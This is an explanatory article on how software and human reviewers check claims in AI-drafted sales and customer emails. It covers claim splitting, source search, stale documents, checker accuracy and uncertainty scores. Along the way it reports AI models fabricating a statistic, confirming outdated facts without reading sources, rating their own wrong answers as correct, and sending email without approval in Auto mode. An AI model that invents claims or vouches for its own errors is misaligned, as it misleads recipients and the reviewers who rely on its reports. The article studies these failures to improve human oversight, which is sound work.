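# Human review of AI-drafted external messages: how to flag claims so that reviewers confirm or correct them

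## What is a verification flag, and where does it meet the reviewer?

A verification flag shows a reviewer where software looked for evidence of a statement in an AI-drafted message and found none, or found evidence against it. Companies increasingly use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to write sales emails, customer replies and marketing copy, which a person then approves. A language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so the reviewer has to do more than proofread. Flags are meant to help reviewers spend their limited time on the sentences that most need it.

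*External communication* here means any message or document that leaves the organisation. The *reviewer* is the person who reads the AI's draft and decides whether it goes out. In sales, the reviewer is often also the sender and may know things about the customer that aren't in any database. A *claim* is one statement that can be true or false on its own. "We can move your files on Monday without downtime" contains two claims, because the seller could be right about the day and wrong about the downtime.

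### From request to sending

With a checker in place, an AI-drafted email goes through these stages:

1. A customer writes in, or a seller types an instruction such as "remind the hospital about its renewal".
2. The drafting model gathers context: earlier emails, the customer's record, product documents, perhaps web pages.
3. The model writes a draft from that context, from the instruction, and from whatever it absorbed in training.
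4. A *checker*, which is software and often a second AI model, compares the claims in the draft with the *system's data*. That term covers everything the checker can search, such as customer records, documents, past messages and permitted web pages.
5. The reviewer reads the draft with its flags, edits it, and sends it or throws it away.

The checker gives each claim one of three verdicts, using methods that vary in cost and accuracy. A claim is *supported* if a source backs it, *contradicted* if a source conflicts with it, and *not found* if no source settles it. Only contradicted and not-found claims get a flag.

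The drafting model and the checker may work from different material. If the seller types a fact into the instruction and the checker has no access to instructions, the draft will contain a claim that the checker cannot trace, even if it is true.

### A sample email

The email below is invented. A software seller has asked an AI system to write to a buyer at a hospital. The letters mark the claims and would not appear in the message.

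> Good morning,
>
> Your contract renews on 30 March (A), and I would like to agree the new terms with you before then. Your plan includes 24-hour support (B), so your team will have cover when you change your records system in May (C). Similar customers have cut their review time by 40% (D). We also hold a current security certificate (E), in case your procurement office asks.
>
> Kind regards

| Claim | True? | What the checker can find | Verdict | Result |
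|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: renewal on 30 March | Yes | The customer record has the same date | Supported | No flag, correctly |
| B: 24-hour support | No | The current price sheet lists business hours only | Contradicted | Flag, correctly |
| C: new records system in May | Yes | Nothing | Not found | Flag on a true claim |
| D: 40% less review time | No, the model made it up | Nothing | Not found | Flag, correctly |
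| E: current security certificate | No, it lapsed last month | An internal page still lists it | Supported | No flag on a false claim |

Claim C is *true but absent*, meaning that it is correct but nothing in the system's data shows it. The seller heard about the new records system over lunch and typed it only into the drafting request, which this checker does not read. The flag on C is therefore a *false alarm*, a flag on a true claim. Claim E is a *missed error*, a false claim that the checker did not flag. The software found a source for E, but the source was out of date.

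C and D are both marked "not found", so the seller can't tell from the verdict whether either claim is a fact or an invention. She can settle C in a second because she was at the lunch. D is harder because she doesn't remember any such figure, but a colleague in marketing might have measured it. She has to ask someone or cut the sentence.

D also needs *substantiation*, which is evidence for a claim that the organisation holds before publishing it. Even if some customers really had cut their review time by 40%, a seller with nothing on file couldn't tell the hospital which customers they were or how the reduction was measured. C doesn't need substantiation, since the hospital knows its own plans better than the seller does.

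*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output too readily, or to overlook problems the system doesn't flag. Researchers call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A seller who deletes C because of the flag, even though she heard the news from the buyer, makes an error of commission. A seller who leaves E in because it has no flag makes an error of omission. The draft is automated output too, so someone who leaves the 40% in the email because the AI wrote it has made an error of commission before any checker is involved.

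### Two drafting tools at Anthropic

Anthropic has published unusually detailed descriptions of how its sales staff draft email with Claude, the company's own product. The reported time savings are the users' own estimates, and no outside party measured them. The descriptions are still good evidence of the order of events between request and sending.

The first tool is CLAFTS, short for Claude Drafts. Jared Sires built it while he was an account executive with 600 to 700 customer accounts and no background in programming (Anthropic, 2026). It runs inside Gmail, and Claude wrote almost all of its roughly 4,300 lines of code. To draft each reply, it draws on a shared Google Drive folder and other connected tools, searches Anthropic's public documentation on the web, and imitates Sires's style. Sires reviews the replies in his drafts folder at the end of the day.

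Sires estimates that CLAFTS saves two to three hours a day. According to Anthropic, he cares even more about accuracy: the company changes its products every 24 to 48 hours, customers ask about the newest details, and a draft that uses current documentation can be more accurate than a salesperson's memory. That is plausible, but Anthropic gives no count of errors in the emails before or after CLAFTS, so the accuracy claim is based on the system's design, not on measured results.

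Claude's early drafts were too long and too hedged for Sires, so he reworked the instructions until the drafts sounded like him. Few people would want the hedges back in a sales email, but a reviewer is more likely to check "I believe your plan includes 24-hour support" than the same claim without "I believe". Anthropic does not report whether the hedges had appeared on the doubtful claims. If they had, removing them also removed a crude flag for reviewers.

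A second account comes from John Albert, a business development representative, whose job is to answer new enquiries and look for new customers. He used to spend around five hours a day answering the sales inbox by hand. In *How Anthropic's business development team uses Claude to run inbound and outbound*, Albert (2026) describes replacing this work with a "skill", a stored set of instructions for Claude that runs every hour. It scans a representative's inbox and drafts a reply to every thread that needs an answer. Each draft draws on the thread, a short set of general instructions, a profile of the representative's writing style, and a knowledge base.

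The knowledge base is a document of the questions customers ask most often, with the team's best answers. Claude reads it before drafting an email. Claude also helps maintain it by pointing out entries that may be out of date, which isn't tied to any particular email. A separate skill looks for new sales leads throughout the day and drafts a first message to each.

Albert's advice to other teams includes the rule "Keep a person on every send", and his colleagues read, edit and send each message themselves. Anthropic's *Claude for Business Development Representatives* (2026), the announcement of a webinar by the same team, reports that the inbox grew from 50 emails a day to "hundreds". If a day brought 200 drafts and each took a minute to read, the reviewers would spend three hours and twenty minutes reading between them. A minute is enough to read a short reply, but not to look up its claims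 in a price sheet and a customer record.

Neither account includes a checker that goes through a draft claim by claim. Both describe stages one to three and then stage five, and the reviewer does any checking in between mentally. If the hospital email came from such a workflow, nothing on the screen would distinguish the renewal date from the invented 40%.

### Marks that a reviewer might see

Anthropic uses something close to a verification flag in marketing. In December 2025 it described a self-review tool that its legal team had built and pinned in Slack. A marketer pastes in a blog post or an email, and Claude compares it with the lawyers' past guidance and marks problems such as overstated claims, doubtful statistics and missing rights to a logo. Claude rates each problem as low, medium or high risk and suggests a fix. The marketer addresses the problems before submitting the text to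 a lawyer. Anthropic reports that turnaround fell from two or three days to 24 hours. Mark Pike, the lawyer who described the tool, still reads every post he reviews.

The flags in that tool include questions, such as Pike's example, "Is this statistic accurate?" Such a question can stop a marketer from publishing the 40% figure while she still has time to look for evidence, but it does not tell her whether a source exists. A checker in the sense defined above would have searched the company's files first and reported that it found nothing, which saves her part of the search. The two kinds of mark also respond to different things, since a tool that judges by wording may flag a figure that has a good source.

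Another arrangement puts the warnings beside the draft. Anthropic's *draft-response*, a published skill for customer replies, tells Claude to add internal notes under each draft, including a "Things to verify" list of facts and commitments to confirm before sending. The reviewer sees the list when it is needed, next to the text it covers. But the same model writes both the email and the list. To list the 40% figure, the model would have to recognise that it had made the figure up, whereas a separate checker only needs to search for the figure and fail to find it.

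In Albert's account, Claude presents evidence most fully when it proposes changes to internal records. When emails and call recordings suggest that a sale has moved to a new stage, Claude proposes an update to the customer database, shows the evidence for it and waits for approval. The reviewer can judge the proposal without searching for anything. Albert describes no such display for claims in replies to customers, where a mistake is harder to take back.

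### When the AI can also send

In the workflows above, the software only drafts the message, and a person has to open it and send it. Other Claude users no longer depend on that step. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that from 7 July Claude could draft and send email through Microsoft 365, once an organisation's administrators had enabled it. Anthropic announced the same change for Gmail in a post on X in August (Android Authority, 2026).

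According to Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages, and by default it asks the user to approve each of these actions. In Auto mode, it can act without asking unless an automated check marks the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns on the same page that the check "can miss risky actions."

The exception for Auto mode is newer than the feature. In August, Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* quoted the same help page, and the quoted passage gave approval as the default without mentioning Auto mode. On 22 October, an update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators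 would get an email before the change reached their plans.

The automated check differs from a claim checker. Anthropic describes a check on whether an action is risky, and doesn't mention comparing a message's claims with sources. An ordinary renewal email sent to an existing customer at the right address is low-risk by most standards, but it can still promise 24-hour support that the customer hasn't bought.

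The limits of the Gmail connection used to ensure that a person was involved in every send. Now someone has to choose a setting that requires this and keep it in place. Organisations can enforce it because Anthropic lets their administrators set each action of a connected service to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual users cannot override the choice. Anthropic's *Gmail* listing has separate tools for creating a draft and sending a message, so a company can allow drafting and block sending.

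The place of review also varies. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explains that Claude tells the user in the chat what the draft says, and the user can then send it from Gmail or tell Claude to send it. Someone who approves from the chat won't see a flag that appears only in the Gmail draft, so the flag has to appear wherever the approval happens. If a message would otherwise be sent without approval, a flag protects the recipient only if it can hold the message back until a person has looked at it.

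The new feature has also produced a real counterpart to claim E. A page in Anthropic's product documentation still says that the Gmail connection is read-only and that Claude cannot create, send or modify emails. The help page contradicts this. CLAFTS searches public documentation for current product facts. If a customer asked whether Claude can send email, a drafting tool that found the old page could answer no, and a checker that found the same page would mark the answer as supported.

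## How does a system decide which claims to flag?

A checker can pick out doubtful claims by searching the system's data for evidence of each claim or by estimating the drafting model's uncertainty when it wrote the words. Neither method measures whether a claim is true. The outdated page about Claude and Gmail would support a false answer, and a model can repeat the same wrong fact every time.

### Splitting the draft into claims

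A source-based check starts by splitting the draft into claims, because one sentence can contain both true and false ones. The practice goes back to FActScore, a method for scoring long AI answers that Min and colleagues published in 2023. *Wyvern* (2026) explains that FActScore broke sentences into "atomic facts" because a single yes-or-no label doesn't fit a sentence with several pieces of information.

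The instructions in *FECT* (2025), a project on checking AI-generated claims about contact-centre calls, split "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was the reason. The last claim is easy to overlook, but it could be false even if the other three are true, because the customer might have been annoyed about the price.

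In the hospital email, B and C share a sentence: "Your plan includes 24-hour support, so your team will have cover when you change your records system in May." A thorough splitter would also produce a third claim, that the plan covers the team during the change, which fails if B does. If the splitter leaves the sentence whole, the checker may find evidence for one half and pass the whole sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error.

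Splitting can also lose context. Once "Your contract renews on 30 March" is separated from the rest of the email, it is unclear whose contract or which year is meant, and the search might return another customer's record. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) points out that restoring missing context can bring up different evidence and reverse the verdict. The splitter therefore has to add the hospital's name and the year to the claim before the search begins.

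*VetScore* (2026) inspected 120 passages from a system that checks answers to veterinary questions and found problems, mostly minor, with how 11 of them (9%) were split into claims. Splitting slightly changed the meaning of five, three were incompletely split, and two contained an unresolved reference such as "it". Emails may be harder to split, because phrases like "the new terms" or "as we discussed" depend on earlier messages.

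*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting claims more finely helped when each smaller claim had its own matching evidence and reliable labels. When the evidence was coarse or the labels were unreliable, finer splitting could make no difference or do harm.

### Searching and judging

For each claim, the checker searches the system's data, collects the closest passages, and gives them to a model along with the claim. The model then picks a verdict. The five labelled claims in the hospital email would go through as follows:

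- **A (renewal on 30 March).** The search returns the customer record. The dates match, so the verdict is supported.
- **B (24-hour support).** The search returns the current price sheet. The model has to recognise that "business hours only" rules out 24-hour support, and the verdict is contradicted.
- **C (new records system in May).** The search may return old emails that mention the records system, but none that mention a change in May. The verdict is not found.
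- **D (40% less review time).** The search may return brochures about faster reviews, but no figure. The verdict is not found, although a lenient model might accept a brochure as support.
- **E (current security certificate).** The search returns the internal page that lists the certificate, and the verdict is supported.

When the evidence is a database record, fixed rules can do part of the checking. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes a checker that compares the record identifiers, names, numbers and claim types in a text with the structured data behind it. It rejected 47.9% of the claims from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.3% of those from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Gupta stresses that these rates don't measure how many claims were false, since a correct claim can be rejected for not following the required format.

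The search for evidence is often the weakest step. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested fact-checking systems on four collections of claims about science, climate and public affairs. When they replaced the passages the search had found with the right ones, two Llama models from 2024 became 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate. On climate claims from social media, the same models were about 19 and 24 points less accurate with the retrieved passages than with no evidence. In the same comparison, a newer commercial model also did worse with retrieved passages than with none.

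They trace much of the trouble on the climate claims to vocabulary, because social media posts and scientific papers use different words for the same thing. A company's collection of files is smaller and more orderly than a library of 394,000 scientific abstracts, so its searches should fail less often. But a price sheet that lists support as "Mon–Fri, 9–5" shares almost no words with "24-hour support". If the search misses that line, the system marks claim B as not found, and the seller never learns that a document contradicts it.

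A system can also mark a claim "not found" because its search missed evidence that is in the files. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which tests a tool that checks numbers in AI-written research papers, counts how often this happens and warns that treating "not found" as an error would be a "false accusation".

### When the source is out of date

Claim E gets past the checker even though every step works, because the internal page is out of date. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) describe a very similar case in *Retrieved but Not Read*. On 8 August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March, but the model searched PayPal's website once, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on the site.

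The example comes from a test with 225 facts that had changed since the models' training. With its normal web search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six other model set-ups identical search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened. This difference doesn't prove that skipping pages caused the errors, because some questions may make models more likely both to skip reading and to make mistakes. In a separate test on 50 sports claims, though, one model accepted the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the right page itself, and never when the researchers gave it that page.

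Opening the page wouldn't reveal the error in claim E, because the page itself lists the lapsed certificate. The checker would need a reason to distrust the page, and models are poor at finding one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models questions whose official answers had changed, along with a document supporting the old answer. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without help, but got 74 of them wrong after reading one outdated document for each.

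"Certificate valid until 12 February" is likely to be more useful on the internal page than "Last updated in January". Ahmed and colleagues kept the old evidence the same in 50 cases and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. The dates alone made little difference. When the text explicitly stated when the evidence stopped applying, one large model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and another in at least 47, although smaller models improved less. These models were answering questions, not checking drafts, but a checker also has to decide whether a passage still applies.

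Software can also remove old facts before they reach the judging model. The system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) drops any stored fact that a newer one has replaced. That would work for a price sheet with a new edition, but not for a certificate that lapsed without anyone recording it.

### How accurate are claim checkers?

Hobbs and Hinson (2026) give detailed recent figures in *GauntletScore*, though both own shares in the company that sells the checker they tested. They also report that, in their own work, an AI-drafted outreach message credited a lawyer with an appeal he had written about but never argued. The message went out unchecked, and their software flagged the sentence only afterwards.

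GauntletScore is a checker that asks AI models from different companies about the parts of a claim and counts evidence against the claim only if two of them agree. The table compares its results on the test portion of LLM-AggreFact with those of the same models working alone. LLM-AggreFact is a public collection of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Each claim comes with a document and a human judgement of whether the document supports it. The rates in the table are averages over the 11 datasets.

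| Checker | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 77.2% | 18.1% |
| Model A alone | 66.6% | 10.9% |
| Model B alone | 66.3% | 11.6% |
| Model C alone (sample of 2,992 claims) | 79.5% | 20.3% |

The middle column shows the detection rate and the last column shows the false-alarm rate, counting a claim as true if the document supports it. Models A and B raise fewer false alarms but miss a third of the unsupported claims. GauntletScore catches more unsupported claims but also flags more supported ones. None of these checkers does well on both measures, and how to balance the two is a separate decision.

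GauntletScore gets 79.5% on the benchmark's usual score, which is the average of the share of supported claims passed and the share of unsupported claims caught. The best checker on the public leaderboard scores practically the same, and guessing would give 50%.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of text. On summaries of news articles, GauntletScore caught only 33 of 57 unsupported claims. These summaries tend to be mostly right with one wrong detail, like a sales email with one wrong date. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, it flagged 59.5% of unsupported claims and 39.5% of supported ones, which is not far from guessing.

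Even a good detection rate can leave the reviewer with mostly false alarms, because most claims in a draft are supported. In RAGTruth, the largest of the 11 datasets, about 8% of the claims were unsupported. GauntletScore correctly flagged 90.8% of those and wrongly flagged 15.1% of the supported claims. That is roughly 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false alarms, or about two false alarms for every correct flag.

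Hobbs and Hinson finalized their software before the test and published its result for every claim, so outsiders can check the score. But nobody else can repeat the run, because they keep the software and the names of the models secret. The test also supplied the right document with each claim. A checker in a sales team has to find that document first, and the document may be out of date, so the checker's results are likely to be worse. Because the human labels only separate supported from unsupported claims, the test can't show how well a checker distinguishes contradicted claims from those not found in the source.

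### Checkers that share the drafter's mistakes

A checker that uses the same model as the drafter, or a similar one, may repeat the drafter's mistake. For example, if a price sheet promises "a reply within 24 hours", the drafting model could misread this as round-the-clock support, and a checker built on the same model could make the same error and mark the claim as supported.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this effect with questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from six models without being told which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the researchers allowed for some models accepting more answers in general.

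Using a different company's model to check the draft should help, but it doesn't make the check independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as judges of AI work and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. The two papers used different tasks and measures of overlap, and neither is about checking emails. A company would have to compare the drafter's and checker's errors on its own messages to know how much they overlap.

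Adding more checkers has the same limit. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), using more AI judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if the judges share blind spots. The paper also recommends measuring a checker's error rate again whenever the drafting model changes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests a reason for this. Weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models make well-organised mistakes that checkers find harder to reject. So after an upgrade, drafts may contain fewer errors, but the checker may miss a larger share of them.

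### Estimating the model's uncertainty

A system can also flag claims without searching for evidence, by estimating how uncertain the model is. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is. Another uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, where a wide spread of likely words suggests uncertainty. A third generates several answers to the same question and checks whether they disagree. Researchers can also examine the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes while it writes.

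Word probabilities are a poor guide to whether a claim is true because a word can get a low probability just because other wordings would also fit. For example, a model may divide the probability between "Kind regards" and "Best wishes", although neither could be factually wrong.

SpanUQ, a system from Amazon and Northeastern University, learns from disagreement between repeated answers and then makes its estimates from internal states. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, built its training data in four steps:

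1. A model answers a question once in its most predictable way, and then 20 more times with some randomness.
2. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, splits the main answer into claims.
3. Claude compares each claim with each of the 20 other answers and records whether that answer supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
4. The claim's uncertainty score is the share of contradictions among the answers that take a position:

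$$u = \frac{\text{contradicting answers}}{\text{supporting answers} + \text{contradicting answers}}$$

If six answers support a claim, nine contradict it and five don't mention it, the score is 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6. A source checker gives similar verdicts, but this method compares the claim with the model's own other answers instead of with outside sources.

Generating and comparing 20 extra answers for every email would be slow and expensive, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict the score from the model's internal states as it writes a single answer. This adds less than 3% to the running time. In their example, a model writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. SpanUQ gives "Polish physicist" a score of 0.08 and "1901" a score of 0.81. She won her physics prize in 1903.

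The main measure in the study is the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen high-uncertainty claim above a randomly chosen low-uncertainty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SpanUQ scored between 0.908 and 0.944 on five models. The scores measure how well SpanUQ predicts disagreement between repeated answers, not how well it detects false claims.

On Qwen3-14B, one of the five models, a measure based on word probabilities scored 0.603 and the model's stated confidence scored 0.593. When the model was instead asked whether its own answer was true, it answered yes for 93.8% of the claims. Qwen3-14B is small by current standards, and the comparison favours SpanUQ because some of the other methods give a whole answer a single score. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about lists such as "Things to verify" in Anthropic's *draft-response* skill, where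 the drafting model has to identify its own doubtful claims.

To test SpanUQ's uncertainty scores, five people checked 2,000 claims against outside sources and found 18.6% of them false. Among the 80% of claims that SpanUQ rated least uncertain, 10.5% were false. Flagging the other 20% would therefore catch about 55% of the false claims, and about half of the flagged claims would be false.

The method cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If all 20 answers give the same wrong date, nothing contradicts it and the score is zero. Among claims with a score below 0.5, meaning that the repeated answers mostly agreed, 8.6% were false. Because most claims fell into this group, it contained about two-fifths of all the false claims. Of the claims with a score of 0.5 or more, 22.3% were true. Zhang and colleagues also warn that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted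 text.

The study used general-knowledge questions and fairly small models, so its error rates don't carry over directly to business email. SpanUQ also requires access to a model's internal states, which companies normally don't have when they use a commercial model through an app or online service. They could still generate several drafts and compare them. The table shows the results this would probably give for the hospital email, next to the source-based verdicts. The last column is inferred from how the method works and hasn't been tested.

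| Claim | True? | Source-based check | Comparison of repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: renewal on 30 March | Yes | No flag | No flag, because every draft copies the date from the record |
| B: 24-hour support | No | Flag | Flag only if the drafts disagree about support hours |
| C: new records system in May | Yes | Flag | No flag, because every draft repeats the seller's instruction |
| D: 40% less review time | No | Flag | Flag if the drafts give different figures |
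| E: current security certificate | No | No flag | No flag, if every draft relies on the same old page |

Comparing drafts avoids the false alarm on C, but only because the model repeats what the seller typed. It would repeat a typing mistake just as consistently. Both methods miss E.

Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two by running searches only on claims with high uncertainty. This would save time on long drafts, but the checker would skip any false claim that the model makes confidently. For example, if every draft promised 24-hour support, the checker would never open the price sheet that contradicts that promise.

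## Why are some true claims flagged, and can the reviewer settle them?

A checker flags some true claims because the system's data never contain everything people know. In the hospital email, the new records system (C) is real and the 40% saving (D) is invented, but the checker marked both "not found". To tell them apart, the seller has to rely on what she knows or can find out.

### Does "not found" mean false or unknown?

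Database researchers distinguish two ways to read a missing record. A statement that the database doesn't establish counts as false under the *closed-world assumption* and as unknown under the *open-world assumption*. Reiter (1977) defined both in *On Closed World Data Bases* and used an airline's flight list as an example of the closed-world reading. If the list doesn't show Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver and Toulouse, a user can conclude that the flight doesn't connect them, because an airline lists every flight it runs.

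Writing $DB \nvdash P$ for "the database does not prove P", the two rules are:

$$\text{Closed world: if } DB \nvdash P, \text{ conclude that } P \text{ is false.}$$

$$\text{Open world: if } DB \nvdash P \text{ and } DB \nvdash \neg P, \text{ conclude nothing about } P.$$

Reiter's other example is a small school with four teachers. The records show that two of them teach a certain student, and someone asks which teachers don't. The closed reading gives the other two. The open reading gives no names, because the school has no record that those two don't teach the student. Most people would want the first answer. The closed reading also saves work, because the school only has to record who teaches whom, and not the far more numerous pairs who never meet in class. But Reiter stresses that it "presumes total knowledge". If a third teacher also taught the student and the school had forgotten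 to record it, the closed reading would wrongly include that teacher in the answer.

Sales records are full of such omissions, because nobody writes down everything a customer mentions. Vague entries cause a further problem. If an account note reads "new records system in May or June", a closed-world checker treats a change in May as false because the note doesn't establish it. The checker treats a change in June as false for the same reason, and the two results together contradict the note. Reiter used an either-or statement of the same form to show that the closed reading can make a consistent database inconsistent.

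The closed reading still works for lists that the organisation keeps complete, though somebody has to confirm that they are complete. If the price sheet names every support option on sale and 24-hour support isn't among them, claim B is false even if no line mentions business hours. No company has a complete list of its customers' plans, so for C "not found" has to mean unknown. It means unknown for D too, because a colleague may have measured the saving and never filed the result. The seller still needs evidence for D before she can send it.

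Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in the fact-checking paper *FEVER*, had people compare 185,445 claims with Wikipedia and label each one supported, refuted or "not enough info". About a quarter of the claims received the last label, which was for claims, whether true or false, that nothing in Wikipedia could settle.

Thorne and colleagues also asked the annotators to keep their own knowledge out of the decision. They advised choosing "not enough info" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" if the evidence only described her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. Claim C needs the same care, because a customer record that names the hospital's present records system doesn't contradict a plan to replace it in May.

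Some later tests dropped the distinction. *TRUE* (2022), which compares methods for checking whether a text is consistent with its source, reuses the FEVER claims but counts the supported ones as consistent and the rest as inconsistent. That is reasonable if the only question is whether a text stays within its source. In a sales tool, the merged label would lead the seller to think that C conflicts with the company's records, when the records contain nothing on the subject.

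### How often is unsupported text true?

Summarising models often add details that the original article lacks, and summarisation researchers have argued for years about whether this is acceptable. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) argued that such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary and are factual given the article and background knowledge. It also noted that the field had no consensus on this.

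In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) counted how many of the additions were true. They picked out 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details from 800 news summaries written by BART, a leading summarising model at the time. Two of the researchers and three graduate students compared each detail with the article and, if the article didn't support it, looked it up in places such as Wikipedia and Google.

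| Result | Details | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and labelled not factual | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents something in the article | 55 | 1.9% |

Of the 862 details that came from outside the article, 51% were true. For example, where an article mentioned "Mr Juncker", BART correctly called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The share of true details may be slightly higher, because the annotators labelled a detail "non-factual" if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it.

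These figures describe a model from several years ago working on public news, so they can't predict what share of "not found" flags in today's business email will be false alarms. They do show that unsupported details can be true, and that a reviewer who deletes them all can lose many correct ones.

Cao and colleagues also tried to separate the true additions from the false ones automatically. Their software uses a model to estimate how likely a detail is given only the rest of the summary, and then given the article as well. It compares these two probabilities, and whether the detail appears in the article, with those of details that people have already labelled. On the test set, it correctly classified 91% of details as factual or not. This is a modest improvement over accepting every detail, which would have scored about 85% because that share of the details was factual.

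The method would probably do worse on C and D. A language model may have learned Juncker's job title in training because it appears in many public texts, but the hospital's plans appear in none. Round figures like 40% are common in marketing copy, so a model could easily assign that figure a higher probability than a change of records system in May.

### How a true claim comes to be absent

The table lists ways a correct statement can be missing from the data a checker searches. All the examples are invented and concern the same hospital.

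| Why it is absent | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone said it aloud | The buyer mentions the May change over lunch | The seller's memory, or a message to the buyer |
| Someone recorded it late | The seller types up her notes on Friday, but the checker runs on Wednesday | Her handwritten notes, or a new search on Friday |
| The checker lacks permission | The project plan is in a folder that only the installation team can open | A colleague on that team |
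| The checker searches less than the drafting model saw | The seller types the May change into her instruction, which the checker doesn't read | The instruction itself |
| The model knew or guessed it | The model adds, correctly, that the hospital belongs to a regional network | The hospital's website |

A claim can be absent for several reasons at once, as C is. If the checker could read instructions, it could report that the seller herself had supplied the claim, which would be more informative than "not found".

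The last row covers both claims the model learned in training and claims it guessed correctly. The model may have learned about the regional network, for example, or it may have guessed because many hospitals belong to one. The reviewer can't tell which from the sentence, and a correct guess gives her no grounds for repeating the claim.

A checker can flag a true claim because it lacks access to the source that would confirm it. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026), a company post about a version of Claude that works inside Slack and similar chat tools, describes a search with this limit. Steph Soderborg, who works on product strategy, asked Claude to find every sales representative who had requested a new feature for a customer. Claude had no direct access to the company's product-feedback hub, so it looked for Slack messages that mentioned items in the hub, and returned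 about 24 accounts. It would have missed any request that existed only in the hub, and a checker with the same access would mark a true statement about such a request as not found.

Some flags would be unnecessary if the software searched for longer. Soderborg also asked for a summary of the product problems large customers reported in the previous week. Claude listed 37, and when she told it to check its work, it found 15 more. Todorova describes another case in which Claude flagged three items in a newsletter, then settled one of them minutes later from internal documents. Molly Villagra, the lawyer in charge of the review channel, replied that Claude could verify all three itself and asked it to try to do so in future reviews.

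The newsletter items were probably in the company's data all along, so the software could have settled them itself without wasting a person's time. Reviewers should get the claims that remain unsettled after a proper search, where a person may know more than the software.

### Do people use information that the software lacks?

*Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, proposed that whether people or statistical models predict better depends partly on how much contextual information there is and who has it. More recent experiments tested this by giving people facts that an AI model didn't have. They involved house prices and X-rays, so they are only indirect evidence about sales email.

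Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, asked 664 people in the United States to estimate what houses had sold for. Each participant saw eight facts about a house and a model's price estimate. The model had only five of the facts. The other three were "unobservables", facts that affect the answer but that the model can't see: the rating of materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating.

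Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the real price after each one, and then estimated 12 more without feedback. Holstein and colleagues chose the houses so that the missing facts raised the model's estimate about as often as they lowered it, which meant nobody could succeed by always adding a bit to the model's figure.

One group received no reminder that the model lacked information. A second group read a single notice before the practice round that named the three missing facts. A third group read the notice and also saw the facts highlighted for every house. The table shows how much closer, on average, people came to the real price than the model did.

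| Reminder | Improvement on the model |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| One notice at the start | $15,560 |
| Notice at the start and highlighting for every house | $20,226 |

So people used the extra information even without a reminder. Overall, accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the groups that got reminders and the group that did not. But participants with less experience of browsing for homes made larger errors after the single notice than similar participants who got none. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the notice made them adjust their estimates without helping them judge by how much. The constant reminders seemed to prevent this.

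One experienced participant disregarded the model because of the notice, writing that its predictions "did not help" because they were "missing information". A seller could make the same mistake with verification flags. Once she learns that the checker has no access to her conversations, she may dismiss every "not found" as a gap in the data and approve the invented 40% along with the true claim about May.

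Participants in the house-price experiment had an easier task than the seller does. They had only eight facts to read, the missing ones were on the screen, and they got feedback during practice. The seller has to remember the lunch while working through a queue of drafts, and she may never learn which of her decisions were wrong.

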